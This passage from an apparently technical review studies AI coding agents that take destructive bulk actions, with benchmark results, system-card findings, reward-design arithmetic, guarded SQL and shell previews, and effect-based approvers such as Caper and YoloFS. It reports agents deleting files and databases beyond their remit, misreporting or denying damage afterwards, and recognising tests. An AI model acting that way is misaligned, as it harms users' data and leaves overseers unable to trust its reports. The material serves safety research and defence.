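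Over-scope rates also depended on the kind of system. They ranged from 14.4% to 37.6% on seven of the nine kinds, such as code repositories and build files, but reached 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Ji, Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher rates to shared mechanisms such as routing, quotas and alert rules, where a change made for one service can affect others. This is close to hidden scale, because the request names one object but the change can affect more. The 77.2% figure is rough because it rests on seven task families according to the benchmark's list, or three according to its stated limitations.

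The near-zero effect of blast radius is weaker evidence about scale than it looks. The researchers varied blast radius only in the prompt's wording and kept the environment the same, so a command that changed one object under the low-risk prompt would also have changed one under the high-risk prompt. The test shows that these agents paid little attention to words about production or shared systems, but not what they would have done after finding 120,000 rows where they expected 340. An agent that inspected the environment and found no difference might have been right to behave the same way.

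The models were also small or older, and stronger models may respond differently. An agent in a deliberately vague test has less information than one whose user has spent an hour explaining the project.

### Why agents ask which one but not how many

In UnderspecBench, agents that didn't act rarely refused outright. They asked a question, stopped at a plan or dry run, or ended without doing either. Ji, Zhang and colleagues found that agents asked questions more often as the target became less clear, but that questions did not increase in the same way when the action was vaguer or the blast radius was larger.

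Their explanation is that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about. For example, if it sees four stale branches, it can ask which one the user means. When the user's intention is vague, the agent has no such list of options to ask about. A large blast radius is a reason for caution, but the request isn't missing any facts, so the agent has no obvious question to ask.

With Haiku in Claude Code, whether a run ended in a question seemed to depend more on how clearly the action was stated than on its blast radius. The share of runs that ended in a question rose from 30.2% with the clearest statement to 63.1% at the third level, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. It rose only from 42.0% at low blast radius to 47.1% at high. The researchers call that flat, though it may be a small response to danger.

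Before a bulk change, an agent often doesn't know how many objects will be affected. It can run a count without the user's help and then ask a specific question, such as whether the user really means to delete 119,100 of 120,000 orders. On this account, agents fail to ask about scale partly because they haven't yet run the count that would prompt the question.

Habits from training may add to the problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues that traces guessing to language models' initial training, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text. They learn to fill in a missing value because the training texts seldom show anyone stopping to ask for one.

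The harness also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped at a plan or dry run. Ji, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do it, but they didn't test this separately. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs.

### What the laboratories test

Laboratories have tested newer models for destructive actions and published the results in system cards, which describe a model's training and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on tasks in workplace software such as email, project management and sales tools. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but each can be done safely. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.0%.

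OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which sets out when to stop and get the user's approval. When the researchers showed the models this policy, the rate of destructive actions fell to 0.0% for Sol and two smaller models too. On these tasks, the written policy helped these older models as much as training helped Astra. OpenAI's examples of when to pause are based on the kind of action, such as purchases and certain messages, not on how many things it changes.

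These were mostly office tasks, so they provide little evidence about loops and bulk queries. In a second test, closer to coding, OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff, had each model produce a new final turn, and used a monitoring model to grade the result. The monitoring model gave Astra 34 flags at severity 3 or above and Sol 73. Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A language model simulated the tool responses with help from a reconstructed workspace, so the counts an agent saw may not have matched those on a real system.

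Astra also showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the cases where either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. OpenAI cautions that a model that shows no failures in a test isn't necessarily reliable elsewhere.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two tests of destructive behavior, one with a synthetic backend and one that resamples earlier sessions. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model recognized the actions as transgressive while taking them. If so, teaching a model to recognize a dangerous action may not be enough to stop the model from taking it.

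None of the results from OpenAI, Anthropic or UnderspecBench compare the same kind of action on one object and on thousands, so a rate of 2.9% or 0.0% can't show whether a model is more careful with the larger action. Benchmarks for judging finished sessions have a similar gap. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a category for destructive changes to a Codex workspace. For sessions of OpenClaw, another agent, it lists attributes such as reversibility and whether the action needs approval, but not the number of objects affected.

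### What training could change

Training can make an agent less destructive in a specific situation. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to destroy data when they came across edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The model scored 0.88 on a new test of this behavior, up from 0.76 for its predecessor. A similar method could reward an agent for counting the items a bulk write would affect before running it.

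To teach an agent about scale, the penalty for a wrong bulk write has to grow with the number of objects affected. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 0.01 for an extra call to count rows, 0.05 for asking a question, and *L* for a wrong bulk write. If 2% of filters are wrong and either check would catch the error, counting raises the expected reward when *L* is above 0.5, and asking raises it when *L* is above 2.5. If *L* is 1 for every mistake, the agent has a reason to count but not to ask, whether the write affects one row or 120,000.

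Asking a question should also carry a penalty. Otherwise, the agent could avoid every other penalty by asking about everything, which would bring back approval fatigue. Ji, Zhang and colleagues recommend rewarding agents for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when it isn't, with a higher bar for recursive or cluster-wide operations. They argue that rewarding only completed tasks encourages agents to act even when the target or scope is unclear.

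Rare accidents are hard to learn from, however. *TAP* (2026) studies this with 1,295 harmless requests in 64 areas of business, where a hidden hazard occasionally turns the obvious action into an irreversible catastrophe. Training three open models with GRPO, a widely used method, made all of them less safe. A method that gives more weight to the worst outcomes made all three safer than they were before training. Raising the penalty within GRPO did not produce the same gain.

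Part of the reason may be how GRPO compares attempts. It has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If 2% of attempts caused an accident and each group had eight attempts, 85% of groups would contain no accident, and in those groups the careful attempts would only look slower.

In its standard form, GRPO also divides each attempt's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose seven attempts earn 1 point each and the eighth loses *L* points for a bad delete. The eighth attempt's adjusted score is −√7, or about −2.6, whatever the value of *L*, because a larger penalty widens the spread in proportion. A penalty of one point per lost row would then have the same effect for 10 rows as for 100,000. The number of lost rows would affect the adjusted score only if a group contained accidents of different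 sizes, which is unlikely when every attempt starts from the same state and makes the same mistake. Trainers who want an agent to notice scale may therefore have to change the method as well as the reward.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains models to plan, make an explicit safety check, and then act or refuse, using another model to judge which of two attempts was safer. The benefit varied between models. The check could easily include a row count, though refusing is seldom the best response to a large one. *Small agents should know what their tools do* covers training models on the effects of their tools. It also discusses the read-only and destructive labels for tools in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. An agent can learn a tool's label once because it stays the same for every call, but it has to measure the scale of each delete because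 that changes with the data.

For that, the training tasks would need to do the opposite of UnderspecBench and keep the words fixed while changing the state. The shop's orders could supply three of them:

| Request | Rows the agent's filter selects | Behavior to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delete orders from closed accounts | 340 | Count, then delete |
| The same | 119,100, because the account list is damaged | Count, then stop and ask |
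| Add a currency code to every order | 120,000 | Count, then update |

The first two rows can involve the same command, so an agent that ignores the state will get one of them wrong. The third row is there because an agent trained only on the first two could learn to stop at any large number, and would then interrupt users who had asked for a mass update.

The request shouldn't mention the expected number. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which measures out-of-scope actions on ordinary tasks, warns that writing the permitted scope into a prompt lets an agent match the text instead of working out the boundary. The size of the tables should also vary, so that the agent can't rely on a rule such as being careful with anything called `orders`. The same three tasks would work as a test for existing models. The difference between how often an agent stops in the second case and how often it stops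 in the other two would directly measure whether it takes scale into account.

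## Counting first: dry runs, row counts and guarded transactions

An agent can often find out the scale of a change before making it. A database can count the rows that match a filter, and many command-line tools have a dry run, a mode that reports what the tool would change without changing it. A careful agent would work in this order:

1. Estimate from the task how many objects the call should change, and write down a range.
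2. Count the objects that the call would change, using the same filter on the same system.
3. If the count is outside the range, stop and find out why, or ask the user.
4. Make the change, in a form that can still be undone if the tool allows it.
5. Check how many objects actually changed before making the change permanent.

The estimate should come from something other than the filter. In the shop with 120,000 orders, the user wants to remove the orders of 85 customers who have closed their accounts. If the shop has 30,000 customers, they average four orders each, so 85 of them should have about 340. These customers may not be typical, so a sensible range might be 100 to 1,000. An agent that sees a count of 119,100 before making an estimate may persuade itself that the count is plausible.

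The reasons for counting first come more from how the tools work and from ordinary engineering practice than from experiments with agents. The database study by Kaya and colleagues compared permissions and recovery methods but did not test requiring agents to count. Its agents had a tool that listed database objects with their counts, and they still destroyed protected data. That result is weak evidence about counting the rows that match a statement's filter, because a table's size doesn't show how many of its rows the statement will change.

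### A guarded transaction in SQL

Suppose the user wants the 85 customers' orders marked as archived instead of deleted. The agent starts with a count:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT a.account_id FROM old_accounts a);
```

If the answer is 340, the agent can narrow the range to 330–350, which leaves room for a few orders to change in the meantime. It then runs this script in `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line client:

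```
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET archived = true
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT a.account_id FROM old_accounts a);
SELECT :ROW_COUNT BETWEEN 330 AND 350 AS ok \gset
\if :ok
  COMMIT;
\else
  ROLLBACK;
\endif
```

`psql` stores the number of updated rows in `ROW_COUNT`. The script commits the update if that number is in the range and rolls it back otherwise. The whole script runs in one call because many agents start a new client for each call. The agent has to pass the script as a file or through standard input, since `psql -c` doesn't accept SQL mixed with backslash commands. If the connection drops before the `COMMIT`, PostgreSQL undoes the update.

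Databases differ in which rows they include in the reported number. According to PostgreSQL's *UPDATE*, the count includes matching rows whose values stayed the same, so if the archive script ran twice, it would report 340 both times. MySQL by default counts only rows whose values changed, so it would report 0 the second time. In PostgreSQL, a trigger that suppresses some of the updates also lowers the count.

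The lower end of the range matters too, because an update that changes zero rows raises no error.

The final check would catch most oversized updates by itself, but running an update and rolling it back causes problems that counting the rows first doesn't. While the transaction is open, other users who try to change the same rows have to wait. The PostgreSQL project warns that large updates can also bloat the table and delay updates to copies of the database on other servers, and rolling back doesn't immediately remove the bloat.

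For these performance reasons, PostgreSQL's documentation suggests splitting very large updates into batches, and its example updates 5,000 rows at a time. Batches also let an agent inspect the first few thousand rows before continuing. However, rolling back a batch doesn't undo the ones already committed.

### Which faulty filters a count exposes

The table applies the range of 100 to 1,000 to the faulty filters from the shop, plus one new mistake in the last row.

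| Filter | Orders selected | In range? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 340 | Yes |
| Missing | 120,000 | No |
| Always true | 120,000 | No |
| Join too loose | 31,000 | No |
| Column from the wrong table | 119,100 | No |
| `NOT IN` with a null in the list | 0 | No |
| Customer numbers from an old system | 352 | Yes |

The range is wide, but the count still exposes five of the six mistakes, including the subquery with the wrong column name.

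The count helps only if it uses the same filter as the write. An agent that retypes the condition may get it right in the `SELECT` and wrong in the `UPDATE`. If a stray semicolon cuts off the `WHERE` clause, the guarded script prevents the damage, because PostgreSQL won't commit a transaction after a syntax error.

In a join, `COUNT(*)` counts matching pairs. The loose join matches each order with every closed account in its region. If the 85 accounts are spread evenly over the three regions, the count is about 880,000, more than seven times the number of orders in the table. PostgreSQL would update each matching order only once, so the agent should use `COUNT(DISTINCT orders.order_id)`, which returns 31,000. The inflated count would at least alert the agent to a problem here, but in other cases it could make a correct filter look wrong.

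In the table's last row, the shop has renumbered its customers, but `old_accounts` still holds the old numbers. The filter therefore selects 85 unrelated customers. They happen to have 352 orders, which would fall within any reasonable range, so checking the count would not reveal the mistake.

A count in the expected range is therefore weaker evidence than one far outside it. With the odds assumed earlier for the shop, a count above 10,000 raises the chance of a wrong filter from 2% to about 91%, but a count below 10,000 lowers it only to about 1%.

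To catch the renumbering mistake, the agent has to check something about the rows that the filter doesn't mention:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id), MAX(created_at)
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT a.account_id FROM old_accounts a);
```

If the last of these accounts closed in March and the newest selected order is from yesterday, the filter has selected the wrong customers.

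### Previewing changes to files

For shell commands, the simplest preview keeps the whole command and replaces only the part that deletes. The loop over `dirs.txt`, which was meant to delete 340 old experiment files, becomes:

`while read -r d; do find "$BASE/$d" -type f; done < dirs.txt | sort -u | wc -l`

This prints 340 if the list is clean and 61,000 if it contains a blank line, because the shell expands `"$BASE/$d"` the same way it would for `rm`. `sort -u` removes the duplicates that appear when one listed directory contains another. Counting the lines in `dirs.txt` would have returned 12 or 13, which reveals almost nothing about the scale of the deletion.

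Even a small change to a command can make its preview inaccurate. People often test a `find` search by printing the matches before adding the `-delete` action. But `-delete` makes `find` process each directory's contents before the directory itself, which disables `-prune`, the option for skipping a directory. The preview could therefore skip `keep/` when the real command would not. GNU `find`, the usual version on Linux, now rejects `-delete` combined with `-prune` unless the user explicitly asks for contents to be processed first.

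It is safer to save the list and delete from it:

```
find "$target" -type f -name '*.tmp' -print0 > targets.list
tr -cd '\0' < targets.list | wc -c
xargs -0 rm -- < targets.list
```

The first command ends each name with a null character, and the second counts those characters, so spaces and line breaks in names don't cause errors. The agent runs the third command only after checking the count. Files that appear after the search aren't on the list, so `rm` doesn't delete them. But if another program has replaced a listed file in the meantime, `rm` deletes the replacement.

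`git clean` deletes files that the version-control system Git doesn't track. The Git manual describes `-n` as a dry run, and by default the command refuses to delete anything without `-f`. Adding `-d` makes it enter untracked directories, and `-x` includes files that the project tells Git to ignore, which can include data sets and local settings. A preview with `git clean -n` can therefore miss files that `git clean -fdx` would delete, so the preview needs the same options, as in `git clean -ndx`.

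A `git clean` dry run can list a whole directory on one line, so the number of lines can be smaller than the number of files. In a reply to Hanlin's Stack Overflow question, *how to use git clean remove all file list in gitignore*, the dry run prints `Would remove temp/`. That directory could hold one file or fifty thousand, so an agent that needs the total has to count the files inside each listed directory.

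rsync copies files between directories or computers. With `--delete`, it also removes anything from the destination that the source doesn't have. If the source is on an external drive that isn't connected, its directory may be empty, and `rsync -a --delete project/ backup/` then deletes the whole backup. Computer Hope's *Linux rsync command* lists `-n`, or `--dry-run`, as a trial run that makes no changes. Adding `-i` prints a line for each planned change, and the agent can count the lines that begin with `*deleting`. It can also run `rsync` with a source and no destination, which lists the source files and would show that there are none.

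`make -n clean` prints the commands that `make clean` would run. In the example from Wu, Chen and colleagues, it would have shown which Makefile deletes the source code. But it doesn't count the files in the directories it names or show what happens inside scripts that the Makefile calls. It can also have side effects, because `make` still runs any command that the Makefile marks with a plus sign.

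An agent's own script has no dry-run mode unless the agent writes one. It's best to build the list of targets once and use it for both the preview and the deletion, because separate searches can produce different lists. A script can also accept a dry-run option but fail to pass it to another program it starts. Preview should be the default, as it effectively is with `git clean`, so that leaving out an option doesn't delete anything. The agent should first try the script on a throwaway directory. If the script is hard to change, the agent can run it in a disposable copy of the workspace instead.

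### Plans and dry runs for infrastructure

`terraform plan` compares the written description of a company's infrastructure with what exists, and ends with a summary such as "0 to add, 0 to change, 214 to destroy". `terraform plan -destroy` previews a complete teardown. At DataTalks.Club, an agent ran `terraform destroy` with a stale state file. A `terraform plan -destroy` using the same file should have listed the production database by name.

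The plan would not have shown everything that was lost. Amazon deleted the automated snapshots along with the database, and Terraform doesn't list snapshots it doesn't manage. The plan also counts a database as one object, however many rows it holds. A replacement needs particular attention because the summary shows one object to add and one to destroy, which looks balanced even though the new database may be empty.

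Terraform can make execution match the preview much more closely. `terraform plan -out=tfplan` saves the plan, and `terraform apply tfplan` carries it out. If the state has changed since the agent saved the plan, Terraform rejects it and the agent has to make another. Without the saved file, `terraform apply` makes a new plan, which may differ from the one the user read.

In Kubernetes, an agent can preview a filtered deletion with:

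`kubectl delete pods -l app=worker --dry-run=server -o name | wc -l`

The `-l` option selects pods by label. With `--dry-run=server`, the cluster checks the request against its permissions and policies but doesn't save the change. `--dry-run=client` skips those checks because it never sends the deletion request to the server. If the label matches 2,000 pods, either preview will show that number, which the original command doesn't.

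These dry runs don't show what else a deletion will trigger. Deleting a namespace, a named section of the cluster, appears as one line in the preview, but Kubernetes then deletes everything inside it, so the agent would have to list the contents separately. The real command also applies the label filter again, so it will include any matching pods that started after the preview.

### When data changes after the count

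The same problem occurs in databases, and putting the count and the write in one transaction may not solve it. According to PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*, the default setting, Read Committed, gives each statement the data committed before it began. If another user commits a change between the count and the update, the update can select different rows from the ones counted.

PostgreSQL's manual gives an example of a delete that removes fewer rows than a count would predict. A table lists two websites, with 9 and 10 hits. One session adds a hit to each, and before it commits, another session tries to delete any site with exactly 10 hits. One site has 10 hits before the update and the other has 10 after it, so a count at either time would return 1. But the delete removes nothing, because it skips the site that had 9 hits, waits for the first session to commit, and then skips the other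 site too, which now has 11.

An agent can avoid this mismatch by using the stricter Repeatable Read setting, which makes the count and the update both work from the data as it stood at the transaction's first query. If someone else has since changed a row that the update needs, PostgreSQL cancels the transaction with an error, and the agent has to start again from the count.

Models don't seem to handle these timing problems reliably. When Kalumin and Deshpande gave two models a list of rules for a database, 15 of the 60 answers checked a rule first, then either made the change or raised an error. Under PostgreSQL's default setting, another user can break the rule between those two steps unless the code also locks the right data. Only one of the 60 used PostgreSQL's general solution, which is its strictest setting combined with retries. At the other extreme, one answer locked seven of the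 database's eight tables to insert a single row.

The guarded script's final check is less vulnerable because it uses the number of rows the update changed. If a nightly job reloads `old_accounts` after the count and the update then changes 9,000 orders, the script rolls the update back. The check won't detect a reload that replaces the 85 accounts with 85 others that have about as many orders.

### Cascades that the row count leaves out

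A statement can pass the final check and still remove far more rows than it reports. In 2011, a PostgreSQL user deleted one row from a table of issues and a cascade removed five more, but the database reported `DELETE 1`. Johnston (2011), in *psql reports back wrong number of affected rows*, defended leaving cascaded deletions out of the count. If the count included them and came to 1,000, the user couldn't tell whether the filter had wrongly matched 1,000 rows or correctly matched one row with 999 dependents. Johnston thought a separate notice about the 999 dependents would be more helpful.

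An agent needs separate counts of the rows a delete removes directly and the rows it removes from dependent tables. To get the second count, it can look up the foreign keys to find the dependent tables, then count their rows before and after the delete, inside the same transaction. If a shop has 360,000 order lines and the 340 orders to be deleted have 1,020 of them, 358,980 should remain. Other users' changes can also affect these totals, so a small difference doesn't prove that something went wrong.

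SQLite's count for the latest statement also leaves out cascaded changes and changes made by triggers, but SQLite keeps a running total for each connection that includes foreign-key actions. An agent can read that total before and after the delete and subtract.

The PostgreSQL documentation suggests previewing a table's `DROP ... CASCADE` by running the command without `CASCADE` and reading the error details, which list the dependent objects. But if nothing depends on the table, there is no error and PostgreSQL drops it. An agent should therefore run the preview in a transaction that ends with `ROLLBACK`, which works on PostgreSQL but not on MySQL or MariaDB.

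### Why query-planner estimates are a poor substitute

On a very large table, an exact count can take minutes. `EXPLAIN` is much faster because it shows the database's plan for a statement, including an estimated row count, without running it. PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* notes that these estimates come from random samples of the table and can change each time the database takes a new sample.

Estimates can be far off when a filter has several related conditions. In an example from PostgreSQL's *Multivariate Statistics Examples*, a table of 10,000 rows has two columns that are equal in every row. The planner correctly estimates that a condition on either column will match 1% of the rows. When a query has both conditions, it multiplies 1% by 1% and estimates one row, but 100 rows match.

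The shop could have the same problem. Suppose 12,000 of its 120,000 orders are from Turkey, and those are also the only ones priced in Turkish lira. If the planner treats country and currency as unrelated, it will estimate that 1,200 orders match `country = 'TR' AND currency = 'TRY'`, a tenth of the true number. An administrator can correct this by having PostgreSQL collect statistics on the two columns together.

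Sometimes the estimate is little more than a default. PostgreSQL's manual shows an estimate of 5,000 rows, exactly half, for a `NOT IN` filter on a table of 10,000. For a table of 120,000 orders, `EXPLAIN` would likewise estimate 60,000 rows for a statement that deletes those whose customers are not in `live_accounts`. The estimate could be the same whether the statement would delete 340 orders, all of them or none.

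An agent can also misread the output. For an update, the top line of PostgreSQL's plan shows `rows=0`, and the estimate of how many rows will change is on the line below. Using `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` is a more dangerous mistake, because it gets true row counts by running the statement. An agent that uses it to preview a `DELETE` will delete the rows. PostgreSQL's manual recommends putting the command between `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK`. Even then, checks that the database postpones until the end of the transaction won't run.

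When a full count would be too slow, an estimate can still distinguish a few hundred rows from a few million. It shouldn't replace the final row count, which takes almost no extra work to get once the update has run.

### Reporting a preview to a reviewer

The person approving a change needs a short summary with the total, a breakdown, a small sample and anything unusual. A complete preview can be useless to them, because nobody will read a list of 48,000 files in an approval prompt. Many harnesses also shorten long outputs before the agent sees them.

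The accident in which Claude Code followed 614 junctions out of an old project mirror shows what this could look like. The figures below are from the developer's analysis of the log, arranged as a preview that the agent could have produced beforehand:

```
Files to delete:      55,550 (expected: about 7,300)
In the old mirror:     7,332
In the live project:  48,218
Outside the target:   87%, reached through junctions
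Includes:             the live project's .git directory
```

A user could understand the problem from the second and third lines, but only if the breakdown uses each file's real location. If it used the paths the script followed, every file would appear to be in the old mirror.

A breakdown is usually most useful when it groups by something the filter doesn't use. For files, that might be top-level directory, owner or date of last change. For the loose join, grouping the orders by whether the customer's account is still open would show that at least 30,660 of the 31,000 belong to customers who haven't left. Grouping them by region would only repeat the condition in the faulty join.

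In PostgreSQL, an agent can summarize the rows that a statement really removes. PostgreSQL's `RETURNING` clause makes a delete return the deleted rows, much like the result of a `SELECT`:

```sql
BEGIN;
WITH gone AS (
  DELETE FROM orders
  WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT a.account_id FROM old_accounts a)
  RETURNING *
)
SELECT status, COUNT(*), MAX(created_at) FROM gone GROUP BY status;
ROLLBACK;
```

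This avoids the risk of miscopying the filter into a separate count, but it has the drawbacks of any large rollback. The summary also still omits cascaded rows.

A random sample works well when most of the selected objects are wrong, as they are with most of the shop's faulty filters, but badly when only a few are. If 300 of 48,000 files are valuable and the rest are junk, a random sample of 20 will miss all 300 about 88% of the time. The agent should also look for outliers: the largest files, the most recently changed ones, files with a different owner, and any directory that holds only a few of the matches. For example, files edited this morning would stand out in a cleanup of two-year-old logs.

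It would be better for the harness or a fixed script to produce these figures than for the agent to describe them in its own words, since the agent could misremember them. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, agents missed or denied the change in at least 26 of the 616 reports they wrote after causing damage. Those agents were small models reporting on what they had already done, so the rate may not apply to previews by stronger models.

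The count must also reach whoever makes the decision. The guarded script helps because even a permission classifier that doesn't receive tool outputs can read `BETWEEN 330 AND 350` in the command and compare it with the user's request.

If the reviewer is a person, the agent shouldn't keep the transaction open while it waits for an answer, since the locks could hold up other users for hours. It can roll back, show the summary and run the guarded script after approval. The range in that script should be close to the number the person approved. If the person agreed to delete 340 orders and the statement now selects 2,100, the script will roll back and the agent will have to ask again.

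## Running a command in a reversible copy before approving it

An agent can count a command's targets before running it if the tool has a dry run or the agent can rebuild the list of targets. Neither is possible if `./tool` is a compiled program whose source code is missing. The alternative is to take a snapshot of the system, run the command for real, record what changed, and then keep the result or restore the snapshot.

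A reviewer can't work out the affected set *A(c, s)* by reading the text *c*, but running *c* in an exact copy of the state *s* measures it directly. For the loop over `dirs.txt`, the run would show 61,000 deleted files instead of the 340 the user expected, even if nobody noticed the blank line.

A snapshot helps only if something then checks what the command did. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before commands that may change files, but restores it only when the command reports an error. That would clean up after a failed installation, but the `dirs.txt` loop reports success, so the system would leave the damage in place.

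### How Caper judges a command

Caper, built by Wu, Chen and colleagues, bases its decision on the effects. The agent works inside a Docker container, an isolated environment, with the network turned off. Each shell command goes through five steps:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command under `strace`, a Linux tool that logs a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
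3. It condenses the log into an effects report. This lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of files that probably hold secrets. For small text files it includes the lines that changed. The report aims for 4 KiB and never exceeds 8 KiB.
4. A separate model, the approver, receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a short reason.
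5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and passes the output to the agent, so the command runs only once. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

Under Claude Code's auto mode, the `make migrate` command dropped three tables. In Caper's run, the effects report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because it had lost data without a backup. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database and ran only that script, and the tables survived.

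The report showed the file shrinking partly by luck, because the hidden code had also run `VACUUM`, which makes a database release unused space. The file appears to be an SQLite database, and those normally stay the same size after a table is dropped, so without `VACUUM` the report might have shown only that the file had changed. A mistaken update to every row can also leave the size unchanged. Caper's report covers files, so measuring scale in rows would require an extra step that counts the rows in each table before and after the command.

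### Results on two benchmarks

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in realistic project workspaces, and judged them mainly by the commands they ran and what changed. Some tasks contain planted instructions. Others offer a safe and an unsafe way to carry out an ordinary request, such as a targeted migration or a reset of the whole database. In the rest, the workspace contains signs that the requested action is dangerous. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused harm in 54.7% of runs, excluding those where it couldn't act or refused needlessly.

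Wu and colleagues ran a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent on the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell, and corrected scoring rules that had flagged harmless commands. They also used 102 tasks of their own in which a tool secretly damages a file, each paired with a harmless version.

| Reviewer | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
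| Range for six existing systems | 14.8–21.2% | 35.3–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two Claude Code rows give the cleanest comparison because both have the same agent and the same reviewer model. The choice of agent also has a large effect. With no reviewer, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm on 52.7% of the SABER tasks.

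Caper showed the least advantage in the categories closest to hidden scale. Among SABER tasks about destroying files, 10.6% ended in harm with Caper and 8.5% with the rule-based checker CARE. Among tasks about destroying data, 14.3% ended in harm with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode. Each difference appears to come from a single task, so these are effectively ties. Caper did much better on code tampering, where 2.6% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 16.7% with no reviewer.

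The hidden-damage tasks show that an approver can recognize damage that the command's text doesn't reveal. They don't test scale either, because each tool destroys one file, so whether the approver would treat 48,000 deletions differently from 40 remains untested.

On SABER, the agent completed 48.6% of tasks safely with Caper and 57.4% with no reviewer, partly because it declined or stopped to ask more often with Caper. On the hidden-damage tasks, however, safe completions rose from 17.6% to 60.8% with Caper, since a blocked agent could often do the job without the bad tool.

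### Observed effects and predicted effects

Wu and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which a model reads the code and predicts what a command will do. They used the same model as for the approver. It read the command and followed its file references up to three levels deep, but couldn't read compiled programs.

| Information given to the approver | Harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
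| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions reduced harm at least as well as observation did, with a difference of four tasks out of 102. But the approver still blocked as many harmless twins as it did with no information about effects, which few developers would tolerate for long. The researchers attribute this to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. The approver blocked every harmless compiled program, as one might expect, but also 46.2% of the harmless plain scripts, which the predicting model could read.

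When the researchers removed the changed lines from the report, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, entirely because of files that a tool had overwritten. A list of changed files shows deletions, but an overwritten file looks much like an edited one in that list.

Observed effects don't make up for a weak approver. With a weaker model as the approver, observed effects cut the share of harmless twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) found a similar difference between larger and smaller models with industrial controllers. It used 15 pairs of cases in which the same command was safe in one machine state and unsafe in another. When given the state, the two larger models judged 13 and 11 pairs correctly, and the two smaller ones judged 4 and 0.

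Caper's approver did best when it received only the command and the effects report, with a harm rate of 1.0% and no harmless twins blocked. That result probably depends on the tasks, in which no user wanted the damage. An approver judging a mass deletion has to know whether the user asked for one.

Running the command first added little time. The snapshot and tracing took about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one, while the approver's decision took a median of 3.2 seconds. Model costs were $0.019 per SABER task, compared with $0.017 for the same approver without effects reports and $0.006 with no approver. The test projects were small, though, and Caper scans the workspace before and after every command, which would take longer with a million files.

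### Staging changes for the user

Zhong and colleagues studied reports of file misuse and then built YoloFS, a filesystem that leaves the final decision to the user. It runs on Linux, on top of the user's existing filesystem. When an agent deletes a file, YoloFS stages the deletion, which means recording it and hiding the file from the agent while leaving the real file in place.

After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them to the real filesystem or discards them, which the agent can't do itself. A rollback can't protect secrets, so YoloFS can ask the user before it allows access to a sensitive path.

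Git allows a similar review, but only of the files it tracks, and an agent can delete the Git history, as happened in the accident with the Windows junctions.

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, the damage went through in 10, and in the other the agent asked the user first. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In one case, it saw that a command for checking code style had deleted two files, found this unusual and undid the deletion.

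In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage. One script copied the source code to a staging directory and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. The real files were still safe because the user could reject the changes. But the experiment didn't test whether users would reject them, and the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code. Finding one bad deletion among thousands of legitimate changes would be much harder.

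On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. In a separate test that included building the Linux kernel, YoloFS took 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Why YoloFS did worse in Caper's tests

When Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS on their hidden-damage tasks, 36 of the 102 runs (35.3%) ended in harm. These included 3 of the 66 runs in which the agent went back to an earlier state at least once, and 33 of the 36 in which it never did. The researchers conclude that someone other than the agent should judge the effects before the system keeps them.

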